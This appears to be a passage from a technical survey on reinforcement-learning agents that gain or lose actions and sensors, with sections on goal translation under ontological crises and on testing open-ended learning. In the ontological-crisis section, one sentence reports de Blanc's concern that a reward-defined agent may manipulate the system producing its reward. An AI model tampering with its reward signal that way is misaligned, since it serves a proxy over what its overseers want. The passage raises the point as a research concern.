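Suppose, with invented numbers, that the learned space has two dimensions and φ̂ stores the row (2, 0) for a move east and (0, 2) for a move north. If β outputs the point (1, 0), φ̂ multiplies each row by that point to get scores of 2 and 0, which become probabilities of 88% and 12%. If a north-east move is then added with the row (1.5, 1.5), it scores 1.5, and the probabilities become 57% for east, 8% for north and 35% for north-east. The agent already uses the new move in a situation that roughly suits it, without any change to β.

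### Training the map without rewards

To learn the rows, the agent takes random actions from the available set and records each action with the states before and after it. Another network, the inverse dynamics model, uses the two states to produce a point that could explain the change, and φ̂ predicts the action from this point alone. Training adjusts both networks to raise the predicted probability of the action the agent took, with a penalty that keeps the points close to a normal distribution.

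If two actions always have the same effect, the inverse dynamics model can't distinguish them, so the same point can represent both. Training the model is ordinary supervised learning from recorded examples, so it usually needs far less data than learning from rewards. The agent still has to act randomly for a while after every change. Chandak and colleagues used 500 random trajectories in a maze and 2,000 in simulated recommender systems. They then froze φ̂ and trained β by reinforcement learning until the next batch of actions arrived.

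*Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations* (2025) studies agents that have to use new actions without practicing them first. The agent trains on one set of actions and is tested on a separate set. It receives observations of what each action does, such as state trajectories, videos or images. Earlier methods assumed many observations per action, while this paper aims to use only a few. Someone still has to record a new action, such as gripping with a suction cup, before the agent can use it.

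### A bound on the lost value

Chandak and colleagues compare the best policy for the available actions with an ideal policy that could use every possible action in the hidden space. They prove that

value of the ideal policy − value of the best available policy ≤ γ ρ ε R_max / (1 − γ)².

γ is the discount, R_max is the largest absolute value of a reward, and ε is the greatest distance from any possible action to the nearest available one. The proof replaces each action of the ideal policy with the nearest available action. Each replacement shifts the probabilities of the next states by at most ρε in total, and these shifts accumulate over the rest of the episode.

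With γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.5 and R_max = 1, a policy's value lies between −10 and 10, and the bound is 45ε. If ε is 0.2, the agent may be missing up to 9 points of value, almost half the range. If the available actions cover the space ten times more finely, so that ε is 0.02, it can be missing at most 0.9.

The proof needs ε to be the distance from any possible action to the nearest available one, and the figures above use that definition. The definition printed with the theorem instead uses the distance from each available action to its nearest available neighbour. Read literally, this is always zero, because every action is its own nearest neighbour. Excluding the action itself doesn't solve the problem, because a robot with only two grasps, 0.01 apart, would have an ε of 0.01 even if it lacked every other useful movement.

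The bound is loose when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, which Chandak and colleagues used in their maze, values span 200 points and the bound is 4,950ε. An ε of 0.2 then gives a bound of 990, which is useless to the designer because it exceeds the full range of values.

A second theorem allows for an imperfect φ̂ by replacing ρε with ρε + δ, where δ bounds φ̂'s worst-case error. With γ = 0.9, a δ of 0.1 adds another 9 points to the bound. Training reduces the average error over the recorded examples, which doesn't guarantee a small δ.

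They also prove that the gap shrinks to zero as more batches of actions are added, provided that each batch can include actions from anywhere in the space. The gap can remain if, for example, the robot's manufacturer only sells new grippers, because no number of grippers will let the robot do tasks that require wheels.

### Mazes, tutorials and editing tools

The maze experiment used an agent with eight actuators pointing in different directions. Each could be on or off, which gave 2⁸ = 256 actions. Another experiment simulated users of a tutorial website with 1,498 videos, based on about 29 million recorded clicks, and a third simulated users of an editing program with 1,843 tools, based on about 1.75 billion clicks. The experimenters split each set of actions at random into five equal batches and released the batches one at a time.

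"Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set" compares its method, LAICA, with an agent that started from scratch after every change and one that kept its network and added new outputs. The better version of LAICA did almost twice as well as either agent on all three problems. The agent with added outputs kept its old abilities but was slow to benefit from the new actions, and in the maze it sometimes failed altogether.

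LAICA was already ahead before the first new batch arrived, so part of its advantage comes from learning faster with large action sets, not from adapting to change. Splitting the 1,498 videos at random also suits the smoothness assumption, because almost every new video will resemble some old ones. A real company might instead release a whole series on a program it has never covered.

### Actions that come and go

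The lifelong MDP cannot represent the loss of an action. Temporary loss is well studied. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) describes problems where the full list of actions is fixed and known, but only a random subset is available at each visit to a state. For example, an advertising system can't show an advert whose budget has run out. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (2019) points out that this model also covers route planning on roads that may be closed.

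An agent needs to plan for which actions may be unavailable later, not just take the best one available now. For example, suppose an agent in state 1 can stay or go to state 2, and earns 0.5 either way. In state 2, the action "down" is always available and earns nothing, while "up" earns 1 but is available only with probability p. Both lead back to state 1. A planner that assumes every action is available will always go to state 2, and earns (0.5 + p)/2 per step on average. If p is 0.2, this is 0.35, while an agent that stays in state 1 earns 0.5.

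Boutilier and colleagues correct this with a small change to Q-learning. When the agent updates an estimate, it uses the highest value among only the actions that were available in the next state. They prove that the estimates then converge to the right values under the usual conditions. The agent can also keep a single ranking of actions for each state and take the highest-ranked one available. Without this ranking, 20 actions could require about a million versions of every state, one for each possible set of available actions.

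The method assumes that an action's availability depends only on the current state. That is reasonable for advertising budgets but not for a broken wrist motor, which will still be broken when the agent next visits the state. But the example shows why blocking the outputs of lost actions isn't enough. If "up" disappears for good, an agent that only blocks it will keep going to state 2 and earn 0.25 per step until it learns that the trip is no longer worthwhile.

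Chandak and colleagues' bound also applies when actions are removed, because it depends only on which actions are available. If the robot loses one of several similar grasps, ε hardly changes. Losing an action with no similar alternative could raise ε from 0.02 to 0.2, and the bound from 0.9 to 9. Chandak and colleagues suggest that LAICA could replace a lost action with the available one that has the most similar effect, but they didn't test this.

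### Four kinds of change

*Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, by Pan, Liu and colleagues, deals with permanent losses of actions as well as additions. It distinguishes four ways an action set can change from one task to the next.

| Change | What happens to the set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | All old actions remain and new ones arrive | The owner adds a suction cup |
| Contraction | Some actions disappear and none arrive | The wrist motor fails |
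| Partial change | Some actions remain, some disappear and some arrive | A suction cup replaces the gripper, but the robot can still push |
| Complete change | No old action remains | A new arm uses entirely different commands |

The AACL method learns a map of actions from random behaviour without rewards, much as LAICA does. An encoder turns the states before and after an action into a point on this map. The policy learns to choose points, and a decoder turns each point into action probabilities. When actions are added, AACL adds outputs to the decoder, and when actions are removed, it blocks their outputs. The agent then explores for 10,000 steps and retrains the encoder and decoder. By comparison, training takes three million steps per task in the simplest environment.

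Retraining could make the agent forget how to use its earlier action sets. To prevent this, AACL adds a penalty to the decoder's training:

(λ/2) Σ F_k (new weight k − old weight k)².

F_k estimates how much the earlier behaviour depended on weight k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for changing a weight with F = 10 is 100 times that for changing one with F = 0.1 by the same amount, so new learning mostly changes the weights that mattered least. This technique is called elastic weight consolidation. The encoder has no such penalty.

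The benchmark includes MiniGrid, where an agent crosses a room using three, five or seven movements. In Bigfish, a fish eats smaller fish using three, five or nine actions, and in Atlantis the player defends a city with two, three or four. At the end of training, each agent is tested with each of the three action sets, and the scores below are averages over these tests. The last column shows the scores of an agent that always had every action.

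| Environment and order of the sets | AACL | Best other method | Every action throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, growing | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MiniGrid, shrinking | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Bigfish, growing | 18.27 | 17.68 | 24.77 |
| Bigfish, shrinking | 10.03 | 3.01 | 24.77 |
| Atlantis, growing | 59,498 | 51,312 | 296,949 |
| Atlantis, shrinking | 32,818 | 19,541 | 296,949 |

AACL was only slightly better than the best alternative when the action set grew, but clearly better when it shrank, although the other methods had the advantage of networks with outputs for the largest action set from the start. On a longer MiniGrid sequence, in which the action set grew and then shrank again, AACL led by only 0.89 to 0.87.

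Growing and shrinking sequences contain the same three action sets in opposite order, so the drop from 18.27 to 10.03 in Bigfish is due to the order alone. After training with the smallest set, agents tend to do badly when the lost actions return. In MiniGrid, an agent simply retrained on each set lost 0.60 on the seven-action task while learning the three-action one, whereas AACL lost nothing on the seven-action task. Such forgetting matters much more for a robot whose wrist will be repaired than for one that will never regain its old actions.

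The large gap between AACL and the last column in Atlantis is due partly to poor learning and partly to the agent's inability to fire to the right, which leaves one side of the city exposed however well it learns.

The evidence that the forgetting penalty helps is weaker than the evidence for AACL as a whole. In the MiniGrid sequence where the action set shrinks, AACL scored 0.80 with the penalty and 0.73 without it, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Extending the penalty to the encoder gave 0.76.

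One formal condition in the paper is too strong. It requires the best policy to give every shared action the same probability before and after a change. In an expansion, all the old actions are shared and their probabilities add to 1, which leaves no probability for the new ones. Under this condition, a new action could never improve the best policy. The method doesn't need the condition, and the experiments don't satisfy it, since being able to fire in more directions clearly helps in Atlantis.

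### An action unlike any earlier one

The motorised key is not similar to any of the robot's old actions, so the robot can infer almost nothing about it from the smoothness assumption. LAICA could still learn from random trials that the key opens doors, if the robot happens to use it near a door. But β has not learned to pick that part of the map, and can learn to do so only through further exploration and reward. Chandak and colleagues don't expect their method to work well for entirely new kinds of action, such as a new category of product.

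The AACL benchmark mostly avoids this difficulty. It uses actions with similar properties and excludes games that become impossible when actions are removed or where added actions have no visible effect. It also covers only growing action sets, shrinking sets and mixtures of the two, so partial and complete changes remain untested. After a complete change, no old action is left as a reference point for the map, and the AACL paper suggests replaying stored experience.

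When the available actions change a lot, a description of them may help more than a map of past effects. A language-model agent can read what a new tool does before calling it, as the models that received another model's skill folders did. The agent then depends on the description, which may be wrong or missing.

LAICA's experiments use 256 to 1,843 actions, but the other experiments with changing action sets are small, with at most nine actions for AACL, 18 in the Atari tests and 21 in DAE's artificial world. All of these actions are discrete. A robot arm's action is usually a list of numbers, one for each joint, so adding a joint lengthens the list and wear on a joint may narrow the range of its number. Pan, Liu and colleagues suggest that the decoder could output a value for each joint instead of a probability for each action, but they haven't tested this. A new hand would probably also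 add sensors, which neither LAICA nor AACL allows for.

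## Adapting when the agent gains new observations

Suppose the table-clearing robot carries cups to the kitchen, and half of them are full. Going fast earns a reward of 1 with an empty cup and −3 with a full one, which spills. Going slowly earns 0.5 with either. The robot can't tell full cups from empty ones with its camera. Its owner then puts a scale in the gripper.

| What the robot does | Empty cup | Full cup | Average |
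|---|---|---|---|
| No scale, always fast | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| No scale, always slow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scale, fast only when the cup is empty | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The scale is worth 0.25 per cup only if the robot learns to use it. This is harder than learning to use a new action, because each of the robot's old estimates now covers more than one situation, and its past experience doesn't include the weight of any cup.

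### One old state becomes two

Before the robot had the scale, it had one state for holding a cup, with a value of −1 for going fast and 0.5 for going slowly. The scale splits this state in two. The value of −1 was a correct average, but it is wrong for both new states, because going fast earns 1 in one and −3 in the other. If the robot copies its old values to both states, it will keep going slowly with every cup.

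Exploration corrects this only gradually. If the robot picks a speed at random 10% of the time, it carries an empty cup fast on about one trip in 40. If its old value is an average over 100 trips and it weights every trip equally, it needs more than 300 fast trips with empty cups, or about 12,000 cups in all, before going fast looks better than going slowly. If it counts the old average as only five trips, it needs just over 15 such trips, or about 600 cups.

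A new action causes less trouble than a new observation, because the old entries in a table of estimates, such as the one de la Rosa and colleagues used, still refer to the same situations. Innes and Lascarides (2019) point out in *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness* that an agent can even complete its old records when it discovers an action, because it knows it never used that action, but it can't do the same for a variable it never observed.

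The robot could work out some of the missing values from its rewards, since a fast trip that earned −3 must have been made with a full cup. But slow trips earned 0.5 whether or not the cup was full, and a robot that had learned to go slowly will have recorded mostly slow trips.

Each new yes-or-no variable also doubles the number of states in the table, so the robot's original 189 states become 378 with one new variable and 193,536 with ten. With five actions, ten new variables increase the number of values the robot has to estimate from 945 to 967,680. A useless variable, such as whether the radio is on, enlarges the table as much as a useful one.

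One way to limit the extra learning is to avoid the table. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides (2019) describe each state by its variables, and the agent learns which variables affect which others under each action. If the radio affects nothing, the model can leave it out of every rule, so the agent doesn't have to learn that the radio is irrelevant separately for each state.

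### Noticing that a variable is missing

Even without a scale, the robot might notice that its states lack information, because going fast in what looks like the same situation earns 1 on some trips and −3 on others. This could also be chance, since grippers sometimes slip. A pattern in the failures, such as ten spills in a row at breakfast, would be better evidence. If spills were random with a probability of one half, ten in a row would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance, so something the robot doesn't observe is probably different at breakfast.

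Once the robot suspects that its states lack a variable, it has to find one that helps. The 2018 framework of Doncieux and colleagues treats this as a search for a state space in which the agent can easily model the rewards it observes. For example, the rewards of 1 and −3 for fast trips have a variance of 4. Suppose half the cups are red and half blue, and 60% of the red ones and 40% of the blue ones are full. If the robot adds colour to its states, the unexplained variance falls only to 3.84. If it adds weight, which requires a scale, the unexplained variance falls to zero.

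This search can easily find false explanations. A camera image can yield thousands of features. If the robot tests 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no features on ten fast trips, about one will match all ten outcomes by chance, so the robot has to check its explanation on new trips.

A state chosen only to predict the next reward may omit variables that matter only later, such as whether the robot has already unlocked a door that it will need in an hour. Doncieux and colleagues list four requirements for a good state: it contains everything the agent needs to choose an action, represents the situation well enough for the policy to improve, lets the agent generalise to similar states it hasn't seen, and has few dimensions. The first and last requirements conflict, because each added variable makes the state more likely to be complete but slows down learning.

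### Knowing that something is unknown

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, studied agents that know their list of states and actions is incomplete. They consider unknown states a smaller problem than unknown actions. If an action leads to a new state and the agent knows which actions it can take there, it can use standard methods to decide what to do next. With one such method, RMAX, the agent assumes that anything unfamiliar gives the highest possible reward, and therefore tries it.

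This is consistent with the cup example, because RMAX relies on the agent recognising a new state when it gets there, such as a room it has never entered. A robot without a scale can't tell a full cup from the cups it has carried many times before, so it has no reason to treat the situation as unfamiliar.

To handle unknown actions, Halpern and colleagues add a special "explore" action that may reveal a new one. D(t) is the probability that the t-th attempt to explore succeeds when one action is still undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed. If the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … grows without limit, their algorithm, URMAX, learns to act almost optimally. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behavior when the undiscovered action is better than every action the agent knows. This holds even if the agent knows the number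 of actions and the highest reward.

For example, if D(t) = 1/(t + 1)², the chance that the action is still undiscovered after t attempts is

(t + 2) / (2(t + 1)).

This chance is 75% after one attempt and 55% after nine, and it never falls to 50%. With D(t) = 1/(t + 1), the chance is 1/(t + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. The sum of these chances is infinite, but it grows only logarithmically. URMAX can learn in polynomial time with this growth, but much slower growth can require exponential time. An agent that tests random actions from a known, finite list has a constant chance of success, so it can also learn in polynomial time.

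URMAX must be given the discovery probabilities, which the designer of a household robot could only guess. The theorem also doesn't cover missing variables, although a robot looking for the cause of its spills faces a similar choice between searching further and giving up. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) extends the approach to continuous movements, where a robot has an enormous number of possible actions but only a few interesting ones, and applies it to a humanoid robot that learns to walk.

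### Asking an expert

Innes and Lascarides handle missing variables and actions by giving the agent an expert to talk to. The expert offers advice only if some time has passed since its last advice, the agent has recently lost more reward than a tolerance β allows (or can't finish an episode), and a better action was available. It then states which action would have been better in the last step, without describing the situation, so it doesn't have to list every variable the agent is missing.

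Because the advice is vague, the agent applies it to every state that looks the same, which sometimes leads to a contradiction. Suppose an expert tells the robot that it should have gone slowly with one cup and fast with the next. Both situations look identical to the robot, so it asks which variable differed between them, and the expert answers "fullness". When no function of its known variables fits the rewards it has received, the agent asks for a variable that affects the reward and that it hasn't yet taken into account. Innes and Lascarides assume that the state alone determines the reward, so a single mismatch proves that a variable is missing.

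They also assume that an agent can observe a variable once it knows the variable exists. In the robot example, the expert would therefore have to give the robot a scale along with the answer.

The agent must then add the variable to its model even though its old records lack it. It could estimate the missing values, but this requires repeated passes through its whole history. It could instead use only recent trips to test models that include fullness and all trips to test the other models, but such comparisons tend to favour whichever model the agent has tested on less data. Innes and Lascarides therefore discard the old records and keep the conclusions drawn from them as starting beliefs.

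Suppose the robot is 80% sure that spills depend on speed alone and 20% sure that they depend on speed and colour. When it learns about fullness, each hypothesis passes a share ρ of its probability to a version that includes the new variable. With ρ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the beliefs become:

| Spills depend on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 80% | 72% |
| Speed and colour | 20% | 18% |
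| Speed and fullness | – | 8% |
| Speed, colour and fullness | – | 2% |

Another setting, K, controls how much weight the agent gives its old conclusions relative to new data, like the 5 or 100 trips in the cup example. The experiments used K = 5. The agent also at first keeps its existing estimate of each state's value, assuming that the true values are closer to these estimates than to arbitrary ones. It then updates these estimates from its revised model as new data arrive.

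Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average loss, compared with the best policy, eventually falls within the expert's tolerance β, regardless of what the agent knew at the start. The theorem for problems with several steps requires a finite number of states and actions, a best policy that always finishes the task, and an expert who knows the true problem and never makes a mistake. It also requires that changing any variable on its own would sometimes change the best action, which is true of fullness but not of the radio.

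In one test, a robot had to buy coffee and bring it to its owner without getting wet. The agent started out knowing one of six variables and one of four actions. It learned the best policy within 1,000 steps, faster than an agent that reset its model after every discovery. The results were similar in a simulated factory with 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action, and in single-step decision problems with up to 36 variables. With a more tolerant expert, the coffee robot typically never learned that it could fetch an umbrella, because its policy was already good enough that the expert had no reason to mention that action.

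These experiments show that keeping old conclusions speeds up learning, but they depend on an unusually good expert, who calculates exactly how much reward the agent is losing and answers every question correctly, with no penalty for asking. A robot's owner may not know why cups spill and may soon tire of being asked.

### Keeping the old odds

In the table of beliefs about spills, speed alone was four times as likely as speed and colour before the discovery, and it still is afterwards (72% to 18%). Innes and Lascarides connect their approach with reverse Bayesianism, a rule from economics for adding new possibilities to a set of beliefs while keeping the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Ordinary Bayesian learning instead rules possibilities out and rescales the probabilities of those that remain.

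In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) derive the rule from axioms about choice. They define a state as a list of the consequence of each available act, so two acts with two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. If a person discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states, including the original four. If she instead discovers a third act, each old state splits in two, giving 2³ = 8 states. A new sensor is closer to the second case, because it divides situations the agent already knew.

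They prove that the ratio between the probabilities of any two old states stays the same when new states are added. When the old states split, the ratio still holds between the groups that replace them. A third theorem extends the rule to states that the person had considered impossible. All three theorems assume that her choices follow expected utility theory at every stage and that her attitude to known risks doesn't change. They depend most on a further assumption, that her discovery doesn't change her preferences between options that differ only in the old possibilities.

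*How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* gives an example in which someone is 80% sure that Jan is politically left-wing and 20% sure that Jan is right-wing. She then realises that people on either side can be libertarian or authoritarian. Reverse Bayesianism requires the two left-wing possibilities to add up to 80% but doesn't determine how to divide that between them. Similarly, the rule gives the robot no information about how many of its cups are full. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine a person's initial probabilities either.

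In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that a rational person may break the rule that old odds stay the same when she becomes aware of new possibilities. In their example, someone wonders whether a cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, then realises that the film's language could be easy or difficult. She thinks the owner is simple-minded and would choose easy language, which she associates with thrillers. Suppose (with invented numbers) that she began with even odds, is now 80% sure the language is easy, and thinks 70% of easy films and 30% of difficult ones are thrillers. Her probability of a thriller then rises from 50% to 62%.

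A defender could say that she first discovered a new possibility, which did not change the odds, and then learned something from it in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because she received no new evidence that could explain the second step. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to similar counterexamples by separating changes in which possibilities a person recognises from how probabilities are assigned to them. He argues that philosophers need a theory of these changes before they can state a rule for assigning the probabilities.

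The robot can run into the same problem. Its only reason for suspecting that colour causes spills may have been that red cups are more often full. Once it knows about fullness, it has a reason to doubt that colour matters, but the rule keeps the odds between its two old hypotheses at four to one. If K is low, new data can soon correct these odds. Keeping the old odds is therefore a sensible default if the robot will go on learning, but a poor rule if it has to act on its beliefs immediately.

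### When a network's inputs change

Adding an input to a neural network is easy in itself. Suppose a robot gains a scale, and its policy network has 64 units in the first layer. The scale's reading then needs 64 new weights, one for each unit. If these weights start at zero, the robot behaves exactly as before until training changes them.

Losing a sensor can do more harm than never having had it. Suppose the scale breaks and always reads zero, so every cup seems empty. The robot then carries every cup fast and averages −1, which is worse than the 0.5 it earned before it had a scale. An extra input showing whether the scale is working would help, but only if the robot has practised with the scale switched off.

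Digital twins, which are computer models that run alongside a machine or factory and use its sensor data, have the same difficulty. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) notes that operators add and remove sensors over the years, while a learned model keeps the inputs it had in training. The review suggests models that accept a variable set of inputs, but calls continual adaptation to changing sensors an open research question. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra, which can use added touch readings, already have some of this flexibility.

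*Reward as Observation* (2026) studies a more extreme change, in which the agent's observations are completely different but the states, actions, dynamics and rewards stay the same. An ordinary policy would have to start again. The paper's method first trains a policy that relies on rewards, which mean the same thing before and after the change. In the new setting, that policy acts as a teacher for a student policy that uses the new observations. The training method, DAgger, lets the student act and records what the teacher would have done in the situations the student reaches. The student learns significantly faster than it would from scratch. Tests include a switch from 2D to 3D observations and a simulated Stretch robot in realistic reconstructions of building interiors.

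This approach works better for a robot that swaps one camera for another than for one that gains a scale. In the cup example, the reward arrives only after the robot has chosen its speed, so the robot can't tell from past rewards whether the next cup is full. The teacher would therefore move slowly with every cup, and a student that only copied it would never use the scale to move faster.

If a policy is a program instead of a network, a language model can rewrite it for new observations. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* (2026) includes a strict version of this task. The model receives the old policy, the environment's source code and a description of the new observations. It has to find the old policy's assumptions, such as the number of inputs or the coordinate system, and revise the program in one round without running it or seeing any scores. This avoids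 the thousands of trips that the cup robot might need, but it requires the environment's source code, which doesn't exist for a real kitchen.

### Goals in the old description of the world

A new description of the world can also affect the agent's goals, because many of its goals and success checks may refer to its old states, such as "every cup is in the kitchen". *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for when an agent's goal may no longer have a clear meaning in its new model. The paper gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it is no longer clear what its goal refers to.

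He proposes translating each new state into the old states it most resembles. The agent gives a new state s the value U(φ(s)), where φ is the translation and U is the old measure of how good a state is. If φ is uncertain, the agent averages U over the possible old states. A computer searches for translations in both directions between the old and new models that let each model predict the other's transitions and observations as accurately as possible.

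In his test, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers that there are five cells. The best translation from ten runs matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one and divided the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other cell had a value of 0, as it should. The result is less clear for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would give the new second cell a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, although nobody had decided that the middle cell was half as good.

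de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and he leaves the case where they change to others. For a sensor that only splits old states, the translation is simple, since a full cup and an empty cup both count as a cup. The goal keeps its old meaning exactly, including its faults. A full cup in the kitchen is worth as much as an empty one, even if the owner was still drinking from it.

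Another fix is to define the agent's goal by what it perceives, such as a reward signal, so that the goal doesn't depend on a model of the world. De Blanc rejects this because the signal is only a proxy for the changes people want, and the agent may try to manipulate the system that produces it. His argument that perceptions give the agent a fixed basis for its goals fails once the agent gains a sensor, because the set of possible perceptions then changes too.

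He also suggests that programmers could specify the goal in one model they understand and have it translated into all the others before they switch the agent on. They would need to know in advance which models the agent might adopt, which is hard to reconcile with open-ended learning. Asking questions, as in Innes and Lascarides's method, is more practical for a household robot. When the scale lets the robot distinguish full cups from empty ones, it can ask its owner whether she wants both kinds cleared away.

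## Testing an agent whose tasks were not known in advance

After a year in the kitchen, the table-clearing robot may have a suction cup, a scale and a few hundred skills that nobody planned. Its owner may want to know whether it is still learning, while someone choosing between two such robots wants to know which has learned better. These questions need separate tests, because a robot could master a trivial new goal every week without becoming very useful, and one that stopped learning months ago might still clear tables better than any rival.

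### Counting newly mastered goals

The simplest evidence of continued learning is a curve showing how many goals the agent has mastered so far. The tester decides in advance what counts as mastery, such as 16 successes in 20 attempts, and counts each goal once. The following records for two robots are invented, and the last row assumes that both patterns continue.

| Month | Robot A: new goals | Robot A: total | Robot B: new goals | Robot B: total |
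|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 150 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 25 | 175 | 25 | 75 |
| 8 | about 1 | 199 | 25 | 200 |

Robot A's gains halve every month, so its total after k months is 200 × (1 − 1/2^k), which approaches 200 but never reaches it. Robot B masters the same number of goals every month and overtakes A in the eighth. A tester who compared totals after three months would choose A. After six months A would still be ahead, with about 197 goals to B's 150, so A would be the right choice for an owner who keeps the robot that long, but the wrong one for an owner who keeps it for two years.

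Such a curve can also rise when the robot learns nothing. Suppose a robot succeeds half the time at each of 1,000 goals and never improves. If a goal passes when the robot succeeds in at least 16 of 20 attempts, each goal has about a 0.6% chance of passing, so about six pass the first test by chance. If the tester repeats the test every week on the goals that haven't yet passed, about 265 will have passed by the end of the year. Requiring each goal that passes to pass again on a second set of 20 attempts reduces this to about two.

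The total also never falls, even if the robot forgets how to reach some goals. A second curve of how many old goals the robot can still reach would show any forgetting.

### Solved environments and useful skills

The number of goals an agent reaches is a poor measure of progress if the goals are trivial or the agent could already reach them. Enhanced POET, a 2020 successor to the environment generator POET, uses a stricter count called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A new environment counts only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents the system has produced so far, and the system later solves it. In tests with a simulated two-legged walker, the count levelled off under the original POET, which built obstacle courses from a few fixed parameters. Enhanced POET used small neural networks to generate the terrain, and its count kept rising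 until the end of the runs.

ANNECS works best for following one system over time. It is hard to use for comparing systems with different generators, because a system that raises a hurdle in smaller steps may count more environments before reaching the same height. ANNECS also requires a system that generates environments, so it doesn't directly apply to a robot in a real kitchen.

Artificial-life researchers had a similar problem, since a simulated ecosystem can produce new mutants forever without any of them mattering. In the 1990s Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues developed activity statistics to separate lasting innovations from noise. Each component, such as a gene or a species, has a counter that rises by one for every time step it is present. Useful mutations build up higher counts than harmful ones, which soon die out. The researchers track how many components exist, their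 average count and how many new ones pass a threshold. They set the threshold by running a "neutral shadow" of the simulation, in which chance alone decides which components survive.

We can adapt the same method to a skill library by counting how often the agent calls each skill. Suppose 100 new skills receive 300 calls in a month. If the agent chose among them at random, each would receive three calls on average, and only about three of the 100 would receive seven or more. If 12 skills reach seven calls, the agent is probably calling most of them for a reason. Counting calls is useful because the agents in OpenKAGE called only about a third of their stored skills, so the size of the library overstated what they had gained. But frequent use doesn't measure value, since a household robot should rarely call its skill for putting out a fire and its owner would still want it to have one.

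Bedau and colleagues used these statistics to classify the adaptive activity of systems as absent, bounded or unbounded. They found unbounded activity in the fossil record but not in the artificial systems they examined. "Unbounded" here means that activity kept growing throughout the record, and even the fossil record is finite.

### Why no finite run proves endless learning

Sigaud and colleagues require that, at every moment, something new is still to come. Three months of steady gains can't confirm this, because robot B may never learn anything again. A robot that has learned nothing for a year may still master a new goal tomorrow, so a lack of progress can't refute the requirement either.

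Extrapolating the curve doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a third robot masters 25 goals in its first month and its gains shrink by 2% a month, so they take about 35 months to halve. Its total will approach a ceiling of 25/0.02 = 1,250 goals, but its average gains in the first three months are 25, 24.5 and 24. If it masters each goal independently of the others, chance moves a monthly count of this size up or down by about five, which hides the difference from robot B.

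A tester who knows how a system works can sometimes establish what will happen after a test run ends. The panel of ten switches, for example, has a finite number of settings, so it will run out of new ones. Similarly, a proof can show that improvement will continue beyond any number of rounds that could be tested, as it does for the endless row of switches. Neither kind of argument is available for a robot in a real kitchen, so the tester can only report results up to a stated time.

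AdA, an agent trained in simulated 3D worlds, reaches a plateau after about a month. Hughes and colleagues treat successive saved versions of the agent as its output and imagine a human observer who tries to predict what later versions will be able to do. They attribute the plateau to the limited richness of the task space and the limited size of the agent's neural network. If more varied tasks end the plateau, the old tasks were at least part of the cause. If only a larger network ends it, the cause was the network's size.

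In *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness*, Stepney and Hickinbotham object that an open-ended system outgrows any measure of it, so detecting open-endedness is itself an open-ended task. For example, if the tester's list covers drawers and mugs and the robot begins folding napkins, the curve flattens even though the robot is still learning fast. Hughes and colleagues reply that measurement is important and that an outside observer makes it possible, but someone still has to decide what the observer measures. The tester can keep the original list so that results from different months remain comparable, and have a person or a model search the logs for behaviour that the list misses.

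### Exploration first, goals afterwards

A tester can compare agents that learn without a task by letting them explore first and choosing the goals only afterwards. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) describes this protocol in two phases. In the intrinsic phase, the agent gathers knowledge and skills that have no immediate use. In the extrinsic phase, it has to use them to solve problems. The paper compares the first phase to childhood, when curiosity guides much of what people do, and the second to adulthood, when external needs matter more.

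The REAL competition (Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning) is based on this protocol. A simulated robot with a camera, an arm and a gripper first handles some objects without a goal or reward. The organisers then pick arrangements of these objects at random, and the robot has to recreate them. The robot doesn't know the arrangements while it explores, so it can't focus its practice on them.

Cartoni and Mannella (*REAL-2019*) report that the first competition ran online for six months and was very hard. It had 75 subscribers but only six finalists. Cartoni, Montella and colleagues (*REAL-X*, 2020) point out that the benchmark combines problems researchers usually study separately. The robot has to learn about objects from its camera, explore with almost no reward, set its own goals and generalise to arrangements it hasn't seen. A failure at any of these lowers the final score, so the score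 alone doesn't show which part to improve. *REAL2020* and ICDL's 2022 edition, *REAL Competition*, kept the two phases.

A robot can do well in the second phase without having learned much in the first. Suppose robot C recreates 42% of the arrangements after exploring and robot D recreates 40% (again with invented numbers). If untrained copies of C and D recreate 30% and 10%, exploration added 12 percentage points for C and 30 for D, even though C's final score is slightly higher. A tester who wants to know how well the robots learn should therefore test untrained copies too.

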